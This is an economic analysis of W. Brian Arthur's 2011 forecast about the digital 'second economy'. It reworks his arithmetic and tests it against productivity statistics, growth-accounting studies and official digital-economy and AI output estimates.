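# W. Brian Arthur's forecast that the digital "second economy" would rival the physical one

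## What Arthur forecast and how he calculated it

W. Brian Arthur is an economist known for his work on increasing returns, the tendency of a product or technology that gets ahead to get further ahead. He also helped found complexity economics, which studies the economy as people and firms constantly adapting to one another, whereas standard theory looks for an equilibrium. He did much of that work at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for complex systems in New Mexico. In *The second economy* (2011), a nine-page essay in the consulting firm McKinsey's journal, *McKinsey Quarterly*, Arthur argued that information technology was changing the economy as deeply as the railroads had changed the United States after 1850, and perhaps more deeply than anything before it. Almost all of the essay is description and metaphor. Its forecast that the second economy would be as large as the physical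 one in about two decades is based on a sidebar of fewer than 200 words.

Arthur introduced the idea with the example of airport check-in. Around 1990, a traveler handed a paper ticket to a clerk, who registered the passenger on a computer, notified the flight and took the luggage. By 2011, the traveler put a card into a machine and got a boarding pass in three or four seconds. Arthur wrote that during those seconds computers checked the flight's status, the passenger's travel history, seat choice and lounge access, and compared the name with security records. They also started adjusting the seating to balance the aircraft's weight. His other example was freight passing through Rotterdam into central Europe. People with clipboards used to register each arrival, check manifests and telephone ahead. Now the freight goes through a portal that reads its radio tags, and software dispatches it,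 exchanges data with the shipper and the depots along the route, and reroutes it if necessary.

Arthur called these exchanges a "conversation" among machines, and he gave the name "second economy" to all such digitized business processes taken together. People design them but do not directly run them. The definition goes by function, and it cuts across industries. The aircraft and the baggage handler stay in the physical economy while the check-in process moves out of it. Nor did Arthur mean the technology industry, since he said that the change went well beyond the use of computers, social media and online commerce. The second economy, on his account, makes nothing tangible. It tracks inventory, executes trades, bills clients and helps to navigate aircraft. (He also called it "the digital economy", which invites confusion with the official statistics that go by that name.)

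Arthur compared the second economy to the root system that a stand of aspens shares underground, which may be as large as the visible trees or larger. He also compared it to a bacterium swimming toward glucose. Biologists call the bacterium intelligent, though it has no brain, because it senses something, changes its internal state and reacts appropriately. Arthur thought that networked computers were starting to do the same for commerce, and that digitization was giving the economy a nervous system as the Industrial Revolution had given it muscles. He drew consequences for jobs and driverless cars as well. One could accept all of this while thinking the forecast of size hopeless. But the aspen comparison does depend on how big the roots are, and Arthur referred readers to the sidebar at that point in the essay.

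### The sum in the sidebar

The sidebar, headed "How fast is the second economy growing?", appears in the 2011 PDF of the essay. McKinsey Quarterly's *The second economy*, the version now on the firm's website, still refers to it but leaves it out, so a reader who comes to the essay there meets the forecast without its reasoning. Set out as an argument, the reasoning runs:

1. Since 1995, labor productivity in the United States (output per hour worked) has grown by some 2.5 to 3 percent a year.
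2. Digitization accounts for 65 to 100 percent of that growth.
3. So in the long term the second economy will add roughly 2.4 percent a year to the productivity of the whole economy.
4. If the labor force stays constant, output grows at 2.4 percent too.
5. An economy that grows at 2.4 percent a year doubles every 30 years.
6. So "if things continue", the second economy will be as large in 2025 as the physical economy was in 1995.

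Arthur called this "a very rough estimate" and said that the precise figures were open to dispute. He named no source for the productivity figure and credited the 65 to 100 percent only to "pretty good studies". He chose the 2.4 percent himself from within the ranges. It equals 80 percent of 3 percent, or 96 percent of 2.5 percent. The midpoints of his two ranges would have given just under 2.3 percent, but the difference is too small to matter. His doubling arithmetic is sound, since doubling at 2.4 percent takes a little over 29 years.

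The move from the fifth step to the sixth is much less obvious than Arthur's wording suggests. The 2.4 percent is the amount that digitization adds each year to the growth of the whole economy, not the growth rate of the second economy. If output in 1995 is set at 100, 30 years of growth at 2.4 percent raises it to about 204. In this calculation, the original 100 is the physical economy of 1995 and the remaining 104 is the second economy.

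The second economy therefore has a size of zero in 1995, so it must grow much faster than 2.4 percent a year, at least early on. By this calculation, it had reached about 46 by 2011, a little under a third of all output, and was growing by 7 or 8 percent a year. By 2025 its growth rate would have fallen to about 5 percent.

Zero is too low a starting point for 1995, since by Arthur's own account computers "started seriously to talk to each other" around 1990. But if the second economy had made up 5 percent of output in 1995, the dates calculated below would be only a few years earlier.

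A more serious problem is that Arthur's sum counts physical output as part of the second economy. Studies of the kind he had in mind divide growth among its causes. If the Rotterdam portal allows the same number of dockworkers to move a tenth more freight, such a study may properly credit the gain to information technology. But the extra output is freight, which cranes and trucks still have to carry, and Arthur's sum assigns all of it to the second economy. The sidebar therefore measures the output that the United States would have lacked without the digitization since 1995. That is a reasonable measure of how much digitization matters, but it is not the size of a separate economy comparable to Italy's, and it does not fit well with Arthur's picture of a second American economy "anchored off San Francisco".

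### When the two economies would be equal

Arthur gave three different versions of the forecast. He calculated that by 2025 the second economy would be as large as the physical economy was in 1995. In the body of the essay, published in 2011, he wrote that the digital economy would reach the same size as the physical economy "in about two decades", or by about 2031. He gave no year for the physical economy there, so the natural reading is that he meant its size at that time. In the last sentence of the sidebar, he wrote that the second economy would surpass the physical one in two to three decades, or between about 2031 and 2041.

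Only the 2025 version follows from the arithmetic Arthur showed, and that date depends heavily on the inputs. At the bottom of both his ranges, digital technology contributes 65 percent of 2.5 percent, or about 1.6 percent a year, and output takes 43 years to double. At the top, it contributes all of 3 percent, and output doubles in a little over 23 years. His figures therefore allow any date from 2018 to 2038, and 2025 is one reasonable choice in that range.

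The other two versions of the forecast require an allowance for growth in the physical economy, which the sidebar lacks. Its calculation assumes that all growth comes from digitization and that the physical economy stays at its 1995 size for 30 years. If that were so, the two economies would also reach parity in 2025, rather than in 2031. Presumably Arthur gave the later dates because he expected the physical economy to grow too, but he did not show how he calculated them.

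It is easy enough to supply. Call output in 1995 one unit and output in some later year Y, and let digitization earn a share s of all the growth in between. The second economy then has the size s(Y − 1). The physical economy has its original unit plus the remaining growth, 1 + (1 − s)(Y − 1). The two are equal when

Y = 1 + 1/(2s − 1).

The formula has a solution only if s is above one half. If s is exactly one half, both economies add the same amount each year, so the physical economy stays larger by a constant amount. If s is lower, the gap grows. This condition is much stricter than the one in the sidebar's calculation, where any positive contribution from digitization will eventually match the 1995 economy.

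With a share of 80 percent, output has to reach 2.67 times its 1995 level. If output grows 3 percent a year, 80 percent of which is Arthur's 2.4 percent, this happens in about 2028. With a share of 65 percent, output has to reach 4.33 times its 1995 level, which at 2.5 percent growth takes until about 2054. Both cases are within the ranges Arthur gave. The table shows the other cases.

| Digitization's share of growth since 1995 | Output needed (1995 = 1) | Year of parity at 2.5 percent growth | Year of parity at 3 percent growth |
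|---|---|---|---|
| 65 percent | 4.33 | 2054 | 2045 |
| 80 percent | 2.67 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 100 percent | 2.00 | 2023 | 2018 |

The share affects the forecast date far more than the growth rate does. Lowering growth from 3 percent to 2.5 percent delays the date by five to ten years, while lowering the share from 80 percent to 65 percent delays it by seventeen to nineteen. The share is also the input Arthur said he knew least about ("No one knows precisely").

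This fuller version gives parity in 2031, matching Arthur's "about two decades", if digitization accounts for 80 percent of growth and output grows at 2.75 percent a year, the middle of his range. The match may be coincidental, but it shows that the forecast in the body of the essay was a fair central reading of his inputs. The outer limit of three decades is harder to defend across the whole range. For the second economy to overtake the physical one by 2041, digitization must account for at least 67 percent of growth if output grows at 3 percent a year, and at least 74 percent if it grows at 2.5 percent. The low end of Arthur's range for digitization's share is below both thresholds.

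In some versions of the calculation, Arthur's forecast still holds when the physical economy also grows. If the second economy accounts for 80 percent of 3 percent annual growth, it contributes 2.4 percentage points a year. Those points are worth more each year when the physical economy is growing too, because they apply to a larger total. On these figures, the second economy passes the size of the 1995 economy in about 2022, three years before his date.

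The last assumption, a constant labor force, makes the forecast date of parity earlier. When people work more hours in total, output rises without any gain in productivity, and Arthur's reasoning gives no basis for assigning that extra output to the second economy. If hours grow by half a percent a year, raising total growth from 3 to 3.5 percent, digitization's 2.4 points make up 69 percent of growth, and parity moves from 2028 to about 2033.

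### How readers took the number

The press picked up the essay quickly. A news item from the Santa Fe Institute, *Digitization creating a 'vast, automatic, invisible' second economy* (2011), lists articles from the essay's first three months in the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *Forbes* and *Bloomberg Businessweek*, along with an abridged reprint in a Santa Fe newspaper. Hardly any of the economists and technologists who wrote about the essay at any length examined Arthur's calculation.

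Some readers passed over the estimate of size altogether. The economist Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, quoted the essay at length on 14 October 2011, including the passages on railroads and the nervous system, but did not mention the estimate. The economist Arnold Kling picked the essay up from Taylor a few days later on Econlib (2011). He was interested in the argument about jobs, and in whether new work would go on replacing old, as is usually assumed. Irving Wladawsky-Berger had been at IBM when the company began its "autonomic computing" program to build computer systems that configure and repair themselves. In December 2011 he called the essay one of the clearest explanations of the digital economy he had read, and compared the second economy to the part of the nervous system that keeps the heart beating without conscious thought. He gave no figure either.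 These readers took Arthur to be making a claim about what digital processes do, which is what most of the essay is about.

Others repeated Arthur's 2025 date but changed the size the second economy was supposed to reach by then. At the end of 2011, Bruce MacEwen, writing about the business of law on the site Adam Smith, Esq., went through the calculation line by line, from the productivity figures to the doubling in 30 years. He concluded that the second economy would reach the size of the "first" by about 2025, but he left out that Arthur meant the "1995 physical economy", and the date follows from the premises only with that qualification. MacEwen told his readers not to quibble with the precise numbers and said that he could find no fault with the overall thrust. The journalist Chris Farrell had made the same mistake a month earlier. Farrell (2011), in *A Digital Silver Lining To The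 Jobs Crisis?*, reported Arthur as calculating that the second economy would rival the physical economy in size by 2025. The disk-drive maker Seagate also made the mistake in a company blog post, even though it quoted Arthur's sidebar in full. The post said the second economy would equal "the economy we experience today" by 2025. If "today" means 2011, the second economy would not reach that size until about 2033 at Arthur's growth rate of 2.4 percent a year.

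The mistake is understandable, because "as large as the economy was thirty years earlier" is awkward and not very striking, and Arthur himself had written of plain parity a few lines away. The blog Schumpeter's Century (2012) seems to have compromised, giving 15 to 20 years for the digital economy to match the traditional one in size. Its author was more concerned with whether Arthur's essay supported economist Tyler Cowen's "great stagnation" thesis, and reported that Philip Auerswald's book *The Coming Prosperity* had placed both men in a line of technology pessimists going back to Keynes. A metalworking magazine's March 2012 reprint of the essay, Arthur (2012), *Labor Revisited*, kept the phrase "about two decades" but omitted the pointer to the sidebar.

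Bill Davidow came closest to an independent estimate, in an April 2012 article for *The Atlantic*. The blog post *The Virtual Economy Hits Jobs* (2012) discussed the article's arithmetic on sales per employee. Davidow thought there was no rigorous way to define the second economy, but he tried a figure of $2 trillion a year, in a US economy of about $15 trillion, and supposed that it was growing by 10 percent annually, as online sales were. The $2 trillion is less than half of what Arthur's calculation implies for 2011. Davidow was mainly interested in how few people such an economy would employ, and he did not test Arthur's forecast that it would rival the physical economy.

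Later assessments are even rarer, and no named author appears to have returned to the sidebar to judge the forecast as a whole, even after 2025 passed. Arthur has continued to discuss the idea without repeating the number. In an interview about five years after the essay, for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers feature *Robots at Work*, he again compared the change to the Industrial Revolution and spoke of a neural system, but gave no estimate of size. By 2017 he was writing about the "virtual economy" in a second McKinsey essay, where he also asked what economic output still measures. His web page *The Autonomous Economy* quotes from both essays but doesn't repeat any of the three versions of the forecast.

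## What productivity statistics show about the growth rate

Arthur based his forecast on the growth rate of labor productivity and the share of that growth that came from digitization. His growth rate was accurate when he wrote but has since turned out somewhat too high. His estimate of the share was too high from the start, and this error matters more because the date when the digital economy would match the physical one depends mostly on the share.

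### How fast productivity grew

*Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, is an annual index of output per hour in American business outside farming, with 2017 set at 100. It rose from 62.3 in 1995 to 94.2 in 2011, or 2.6 percent a year. Arthur's range of 2.5 to 3 percent was therefore right for the years he could see, but growth in those years was unusually fast. From 1987 to 1995 the index had grown by little more than 1.5 percent a year. It then grew by 3.1 percent a year until 2004, and it jumped again in 2009 and 2010, as firms came through the recession with far fewer hours of work. From 2010 to 2019 it grew by only about 1 percent a year.

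The Bureau of Labor Statistics usually reports averages over whole business cycles, which smooth out jumps of this kind. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in November, puts productivity growth at 1.5 percent a year from late 2007 to late 2019 and 2.2 percent a year from then until the third quarter of 2026. The August edition, published before the government revised its GDP data, gave 2.1 percent up to mid-2026. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but single quarters are erratic, and the rise over the full year was 2.1 percent.

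For 12 of the 30 years in Arthur's calculation, productivity growth from all sources was well below the 2.4 percent a year that he assigned to digitization alone. Growth over the whole period was also lower, at about 2.2 percent a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2026 update of the annual index gives 118.4 for 2025, which is 90 percent above the 1995 level. Arthur's 2.4 percent would have given a rise of 104 percent, and his range for productivity growth as a whole implied a rise of 110 to 143 percent.

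Productivity grew 90 percent, compared with the 104 percent Arthur's extrapolation implied, which is a respectable result over 30 years. At the recent pace, productivity will double from its 1995 level by 2027 or 2028. If digitization had caused all of the growth, the second economy would match the size of the 1995 economy only two or three years later than Arthur calculated.

However, nonfarm business makes up only about 76 percent of GDP, and Arthur applied his rate to the whole economy. The BLS leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households because their output is hard to measure separately from what it costs to produce. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026) describes a joint account that divides the whole economy's output growth among its sources. Total output grew by 2.33 percent a year over those years,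 which is again less than 2.4 percent and includes the growth that came from more people working.

### How much of the growth was digital

Economists use growth accounting to estimate digitization's share of productivity growth, and they count two contributions from information technology. The first is the rise in output per hour when firms give each worker more capital in the form of computers and software, which economists estimate from the income the equipment earns. If computers and software earn 5 percent of all income and their quantity per hour worked grows by 10 percent a year, they contribute half a percentage point to productivity growth. The second is rising efficiency in the industries that make the technology. When a chip plant gets far more computing power from the same labor and machinery, its total factor productivity rises, which adds to national productivity in proportion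 to the industry's size.

Growth accounting credits information technology with only a normal return on the equipment. If the freight portal in Rotterdam saves the port much more than it cost, any gain beyond that return goes into the port's total factor productivity, where nobody can tell it apart from the effect of better management or a new crane. The published estimates are therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of digitization's effect.

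Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, found in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000) that information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the speed-up in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s. That speed-up was about one percentage point. Their figure is close to Arthur's unsourced 65 to 100 percent, but his calculation requires a share of all productivity growth, not just of the increase.

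*Digital Prosperity* (2007), a report by Robert Atkinson and Andrew McKay for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, is an even closer match. Atkinson and McKay credited information technology with two-thirds of the growth in total factor productivity between 1995 and 2002, and with virtually all of the growth in labor productivity. Together these figures give Arthur's range almost exactly, but they are shares of different totals, not low and high estimates of the same thing, because total factor productivity is only one part of labor productivity growth. Arthur may have taken his range from this report, but that is a guess.

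In *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2008), Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh found that information technology accounted for 59 percent of labor productivity growth from 1995 to 2000, the best years of the boom, and 38 percent from 2000 to 2006. Both shares, published three years before Arthur's essay, were below his range. David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel continued the measurements in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). They found that the digital contribution fell from 1.50 percentage points a year in 1995–2004 to 0.64 points in 2004–2012. Its share fell only from 49 to 41 percent because growth from other sources also slowed.

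In the production account, which extends the estimates to 2024, the Bureau of Economic Analysis attributes 0.22 percentage points of annual output growth to computer hardware and communications equipment and 0.20 points to software. Efficiency gains among makers of computers and electronics add 0.169 points. That is over a quarter of all growth in total factor productivity, though the industry accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the economy's value added. Software publishing, data processing, computer systems design and telecommunications add about 0.18 points. Together, these contributions total about 0.77 points, a third of all output growth.

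Putting the digital share of growth at a third is a little unfair to Arthur, because he assumed a constant labor force and total growth includes the contribution of additional and better-educated workers. Without that contribution (0.58 points), 1.75 points of growth remain, and the digital share of that is 44 percent.

The digital economy can match the physical one only if digitization accounts for more than half of all growth since 1995. The table applies the crossover formula to each estimate, assuming its growth rate and share stayed constant from 1995 onward.

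| Estimate | Years | Growth, percent a year | Digital contribution, points | Digital share | Year of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh | 1995–2000 | 2.70 | 1.59 | 59 percent | about 2066 |
| Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh | 2000–2006 | 2.50 | 0.96 | 38 percent | never |
| Byrne, Oliner and Sichel | 1995–2004 | 3.06 | 1.50 | 49 percent | never |
| Byrne, Oliner and Sichel | 2004–2012 | 1.56 | 0.64 | 41 percent | never |
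| Bureau of Economic Analysis, without labor's contribution | 1997–2024 | 1.75 | 0.77 | 44 percent | never |

The conclusion that the share never reached the threshold is less firm than it looks, because 49 percent is very close to the threshold and the estimates leave out the gains that technology brings to the industries that use it. Retail had the second-largest gain in total factor productivity of any industry in the production account, 0.10 points a year, and some of that must have come from barcodes, inventory software and online ordering. Attributing all of the gains in retail and wholesale trade to digitization raises its share from 44 to 50 percent.

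The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) provides the data for a rough upper limit on digitization's share of labor productivity growth. From 2000 to 2007, labor productivity grew by 2.7 percent a year. Changes in the makeup of the workforce, such as more education, contributed 0.3 percentage points, research and development 0.1, and buildings, vehicles and other ordinary capital 0.4. If digitization caused all the rest, including all growth in total factor productivity, its share was 70 percent. The same calculation for 2007 to 2019 gives 67 percent.

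Arthur's lower limit of 65 percent is therefore barely conceivable, if nearly all efficiency gains in American business came from digitization. The share of 80 percent or more behind his 2.4 percent is not conceivable unless one also credits digitization with the gains from warehouses and college degrees. Even with a share of 70 percent and the actual growth rate of about 2.2 percent, the digital economy would not match the physical one until the mid-2050s.

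The second economy comes closer to meeting Arthur's easier test, which is to match the size of the 1995 economy. If Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's figure of 49 percent applies up to 2004 and their figure of 41 percent applies after that, the second economy had reached about 40 percent of the 1995 economy by 2025 and would match it in about 2050. Arthur's calculation put it at 104 percent in 2025.

### Whether the gains are over or late

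Economists dispute the assumption above that the slowdown after 2004 reflects the effects of digitization. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) that the computer revolution had begun around 1960 and peaked in the late 1990s. In his view, computers had replaced most tedious clerical work long before. Airline reservation systems arrived in the 1970s, and by 1980 barcode scanners and cash machines were spreading through shops and banks. He thought invention since 2000 had mostly produced smaller and cleverer devices for entertainment and communication, which do little to raise output per hour.

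Gordon and Arthur drew different conclusions from much the same machines. Arthur saw the check-in kiosk as an early sign of a new economy, but on Gordon's account it would be a late refinement of a system that had already delivered most of its savings. The statistics for the 2010s fit Gordon's account better. If the processes Arthur described were spreading as fast as he believed, they did so during one of the weakest periods of productivity growth in the whole series.

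Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson interpreted that weak stretch differently in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017). General-purpose technologies, which most industries can use and build on, have been slow to raise productivity before. About half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, some 30 years after alternating current became practical. The large gains came only after owners redesigned their plants around electric motors, and productivity then surged in the 1920s.

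In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the three economists explained how such a delay can distort the statistics. A firm that installs new software also spends time retraining its staff and reorganizing its work. Those hours count as an input, but the resulting know-how doesn't count as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later, the know-how helps produce goods that do count, and measured productivity is too high. After correcting for this kind of unmeasured investment related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level.

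Even this large correction does not make Arthur's date right. If all of it had built up since 1995, still applied in 2025, and belonged entirely to the second economy, the second economy would have reached about 70 percent of the 1995 economy, instead of 40. Delayed gains help Arthur's case more as a reason to expect faster growth later, though his extrapolation assumed no delay.

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson reopened the argument by writing in the *Financial Times* that a productivity take-off from AI was now visible. He estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and suggested that the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. He cited the government's downward revision of its count of new jobs by about 400,000, while output kept growing, by 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter.

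The official figures since then have been lower. The August edition of *Productivity and Costs* put productivity growth in 2025 at 2.1 percent, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised that to 2.3 percent in November. Output in nonfarm business turned out to have grown at an annual rate of only 1.0 percent in the fourth quarter, which explains part of the gap. The November revision also put productivity growth in 2024 at 3.2 percent, so growth slowed in 2025. Year-on-year growth also slowed during 2026, from 2.8 percent in the first quarter to 2.3 percent in the second and 2.1 percent in the third.

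Productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, but how much faster depends on the starting year. The annual index grew by 2.5 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, a period that begins with the arrival of ChatGPT and fits Brynjolfsson's account well. But productivity fell in 2022, and measured from 2021, growth was only about 1.5 percent a year, the same as between 2007 and 2019.

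The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The Bureau of Economic Analysis found that total factor productivity grew faster than the national average in nine of the 11 industries that used AI most between 2021 and 2024, but warned that this does not show that AI was the cause. Across the whole economy, total factor productivity grew 0.60 percent a year in that period, slightly less than the 0.66 percent before it. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026), a British research center's commentary on the American figures, mentions speculation that the changing status of foreign-born workers explains the pickup. If unauthorized immigrants are still working but missing from the employment data, measured hours are too low and productivity looks higher than it is.

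Productivity growth would have to rise very sharply for the second economy to match the physical one by Arthur's later dates. If the second economy starts at 40 percent of the size of the whole 1995 economy and the physical one at 150 percent, parity by 2031 would require productivity growth of almost 8 percent a year, all of it from digitization. Parity by 2041, the end of his "two to three decades", would require 2.9 percent a year, also entirely from digitization. That is about twice the contribution that Byrne, Oliner and Sichel measured during the boom of 1995 to 2004, and it would have to last 16 years.

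## How large the digital economy is by different measures

The estimates so far of the second economy's size are inferred from growth rates. Government statisticians have also measured the digital economy directly, by adding up what it produces in a year. They put it at about a tenth of GDP, but it would have to be half to equal the physical economy.

### The official account

From 2018 to 2023 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, published a satellite account of the digital economy. A satellite account is an official supplement to the national accounts that isolates one kind of activity. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes how the agency's economists build one. They start from tables of what every industry makes and buys and pick out the relevant products, using outside data to split any that are only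 partly relevant. They then calculate the value added, which is output minus the inputs that industries buy from one another. Value added across the whole economy sums to GDP, so they can state the result as a share of GDP.

*New and Revised Statistics of the U.S. Digital Economy, 2005–2021* (Highfill and Surfield, 2022) puts the digital economy at $2.41 trillion in 2021, or 10.3 percent of GDP. Services that customers pay for, such as telephone, internet and cloud services, contributed $939 billion, hardware and software $911 billion, and e-commerce $559 billion. The e-commerce figure covers only the margins of retailers and wholesalers, in proportion to the share of their sales that they make online, and leaves out the value of the goods.

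The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) infographic *Digital Economy* puts the digital economy at $2.6 trillion, or 10.0 percent of GDP, in 2022. The BEA revised its figures for earlier years at the same time, so the lower share does not show that the digital economy shrank. The BEA's *U.S. Digital Economy* (2023) reports that digital value added grew by 6.3 percent in 2022 after inflation, while GDP grew by 1.9 percent. No later figure exists because the agency dropped the account in July 2024, along with many other tables, for lack of money or staff, according to its list of discontinued or delayed statistics.

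By Arthur's calculation, the second economy would have made up about 46 percent of output by 2021. The official figure for the digital economy also falls well short of his easier test, the size of the whole economy in 1995. The BEA's figures imply that GDP was about $8.6 trillion in 1997, so the digital economy of 2022 was 30 percent as large as the whole economy of 1997, and less than that after adjusting for inflation.

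The BEA measured something different from Arthur's second economy. Its account includes laptops, telephone service and cable television, which he would have counted as part of the physical economy or ignored. Telecommunications alone had sales of $802 billion in 2021, more than four times those of cloud services.

### How falling prices hold the share down

The digital economy can grow very fast and still be a small share of GDP. The 2019 edition of the account, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Measuring the Digital Economy*, found that digital value added grew by 9.9 percent a year from 1998 to 2017 after adjusting for price changes, compared with 2.3 percent for the whole economy. Its share of GDP rose only from 5.9 percent in 1997 to 6.9 percent in 2017.

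The growth rates are based on quantities and the share on amounts of money. Between 1997 and 2017, the price of digital output fell steeply while most other prices rose. The table gives the approximate changes that the BEA's figures imply.

| | Quantity in 2017 (1997 = 1) | Change in price | Value in dollars in 2017 (1997 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 29 | down 97 percent | 0.96 |
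| Whole digital economy | 6.6 | down 60 percent | 2.7 |
| Whole US economy | 1.6 | up 44 percent | 2.3 |

Hardware, the extreme case, grew by 18.4 percent a year in quantity, which includes improvements in quality such as faster chips. Its value added still fell, from $100.3 billion to $96.3 billion, because the same computing power cost so much less. For an industry's share of GDP to rise, its quantity must outgrow the rest of the economy by more than its relative price falls. The digital economy as a whole narrowly met this condition, growing by about 5 percent a year in dollars while GDP grew by a little over 4 percent.

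The digital economy's apparent size therefore depends heavily on which year's prices are used. Digital output in 2017 would be about a quarter of GDP at 1997 prices, while digital output in 1997 would be less than 2 percent of GDP at 2017 prices. Both figures are rough because inflation-adjusted series like these do not add up exactly. Arthur's forecast looks better at the old prices, but hardly anyone would have bought the computing power of a 2017 telephone at its 1997 price. To compare the digital and physical economies in a given year, it makes more sense to use that year's prices.

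The 6.9 percent for 2017 and the 10.3 percent for 2021 also aren't directly comparable, because they cover different products. The 2019 edition covered only products that the BEA classed as "primarily digital". Later editions added the digital part of mixed products, such as a clothing store's online sales. Growth rates also depend on the edition. The BEA first estimated that the digital economy grew by 5.6 percent a year from 2006 to 2016. A year later, it raised that estimate to 7.8 percent, after an update that included new price indexes for software and cell phones. Its estimate of growth in the whole economy stayed at 1.5 percent a year.

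### The GDP of an AI island

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) treats all American AI data centers and research laboratories as if they were on an island that imports electricity, equipment and labor and exports the output of AI models. The island's GDP is the value of its final products minus its imports. Training a new model counts as investment, much as research and development does in the national accounts.

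The island has no published accounts, so the two economists estimated its output from electricity use. They converted the power going into AI data centers into hours of work by each type of chip, then multiplied the hours by the going rental rate. This gave $219 billion of computing in 2025. They assumed that half of it went to research and training and half to running models for users, and that AI companies sold the second half for 1.5 times the cost of the computing. After they subtracted electricity and labor, $251 billion remained, which is close to the revenue of US passenger airlines and less than 1 percent of GDP. The equal split is a guess based on anecdotal evidence, and the economists had little information about the companies' profit margins.

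Measured in dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in 2025. Adjusted for quality, it grew by more than 2,600 percent, almost the same rate as the year before. The difference again comes from falling prices. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests, and allowed for the longer answers that newer models give. On this measure, the price of AI output fell by 94 percent a year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much as a year earlier.

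The size of the AI GDP depends heavily on which year's prices are used. At 2023 prices, the AI GDP of 2025 is $31.2 trillion, more than the GDP of the United States, which could be read as fulfilling Arthur's forecast in a part of the digital economy that barely existed when he made it. But as with the 1997 price of a telephone's computing power, nobody would have bought the later quantity at the earlier price. At 2025 prices, the AI GDP of 2023 is only about $340 million, compared with $42 billion at the prices of the time. Korinek and McKelvey warn that better test scores may not bring a matching gain in economic value. They calculate that if all the quality improvement had passed into final products, it would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025, which they regard as an upper limit.

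The BEA's 10 percent is the share of the nation's income that comes from making and selling digital products of every kind. Korinek and McKelvey's $251 billion is the income from AI computation, in whatever industry it takes place. They leave out telephone service, online shopping and ordinary business software, and they treat chips as an import even when an American factory makes them. Some activities, such as renting out cloud computers to run AI models, belong to both measures, so adding the two would count those activities twice.

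The island is conceptually closer to the second economy because it separates computation from human work. However, it excludes conventional software, which Arthur's check-in kiosk and freight portal ran on.

### Whether GDP misses the second economy

Arthur (2017), in *Where is technology taking the economy?*, argued that GDP and productivity statistics no longer measured digital progress properly. GDP adds up goods and services at their prices, and many digital services have no price. When people send email instead of buying stamps, GDP falls even though they can communicate more easily. Arthur acknowledged that email may also help other businesses produce more and that laid-off postal workers may find more productive jobs, but he thought the statistics were still biased downward overall.

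He then imagined an economy in which automatic processes supply everything people need, from food to entertainment. Nobody has a job or a wage, and nothing has a price, so GDP and productivity are zero even though everyone's needs are met.

This is the effect of falling prices taken to its limit. Hardware became 97 percent cheaper and kept nearly all of its dollar value, but a product that becomes free has none. The thought experiment is sound, and it counts against judging the second economy by its share of GDP, since a completely successful second economy would then have no size. It also undermines the original forecast, because if productivity statistics are too poor to test the forecast, they were also too poor to base it on. Arthur relied on them, remarking only that some economists thought they understated the effect of information technology.

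Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, examined whether unmeasured digital benefits could explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. He calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, US output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. If mismeasurement explained the whole slowdown, GDP must have missed roughly that much additional value from new products.

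Syverson compared this sum with published estimates of the consumer surplus from internet access, meaning the value users get beyond what they pay. After he updated the estimates to 2015, most were less than 5 percent of the missing output. The largest, $842 billion, was under a third. It came from a method that treats time spent online as a form of spending. Syverson applied this method generously, valuing every hour of leisure at the average after-tax wage of $21.90, even for people without jobs.

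Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Productivity slowed in 29 of the 30 countries Syverson examined, and the size of the slowdown had no clear relation to how many households had broadband or how large the technology industries were. To account for all the missing output, the value added of the American industries that make computers, software and information services would have had to grow by 440 percent after inflation between 2004 and 2015, rather than the measured 64 percent.

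Arthur was therefore probably right about the direction of the bias, but it is too small to make his forecast correct. The US economy of 1995 was worth about $11 trillion in 2015 dollars, and even the $842 billion is less than 8 percent of that. Adding it would raise the earlier estimate of the second economy in 2025 from 40 percent of the 1995 economy to a little under half.

Syverson's figures predate ChatGPT and similar tools, which many people use without paying. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated that the average user would want $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. The number of users also grew, so the estimated yearly consumer surplus rose from $116 billion to $172 billion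 between those dates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page gives a figure of $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, as the average valuation fell slightly.

The answers are hypothetical, and the average depends heavily on enthusiasts. In March 2026 the median user would have accepted about $11. But 12 percent of users refused even $500, and the researchers counted no value above that, so the total could be too low. Either way, the total is many times the roughly $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on these tools in 2025, which fits Arthur's point about unpriced services. The total is also less than 1 percent of GDP.

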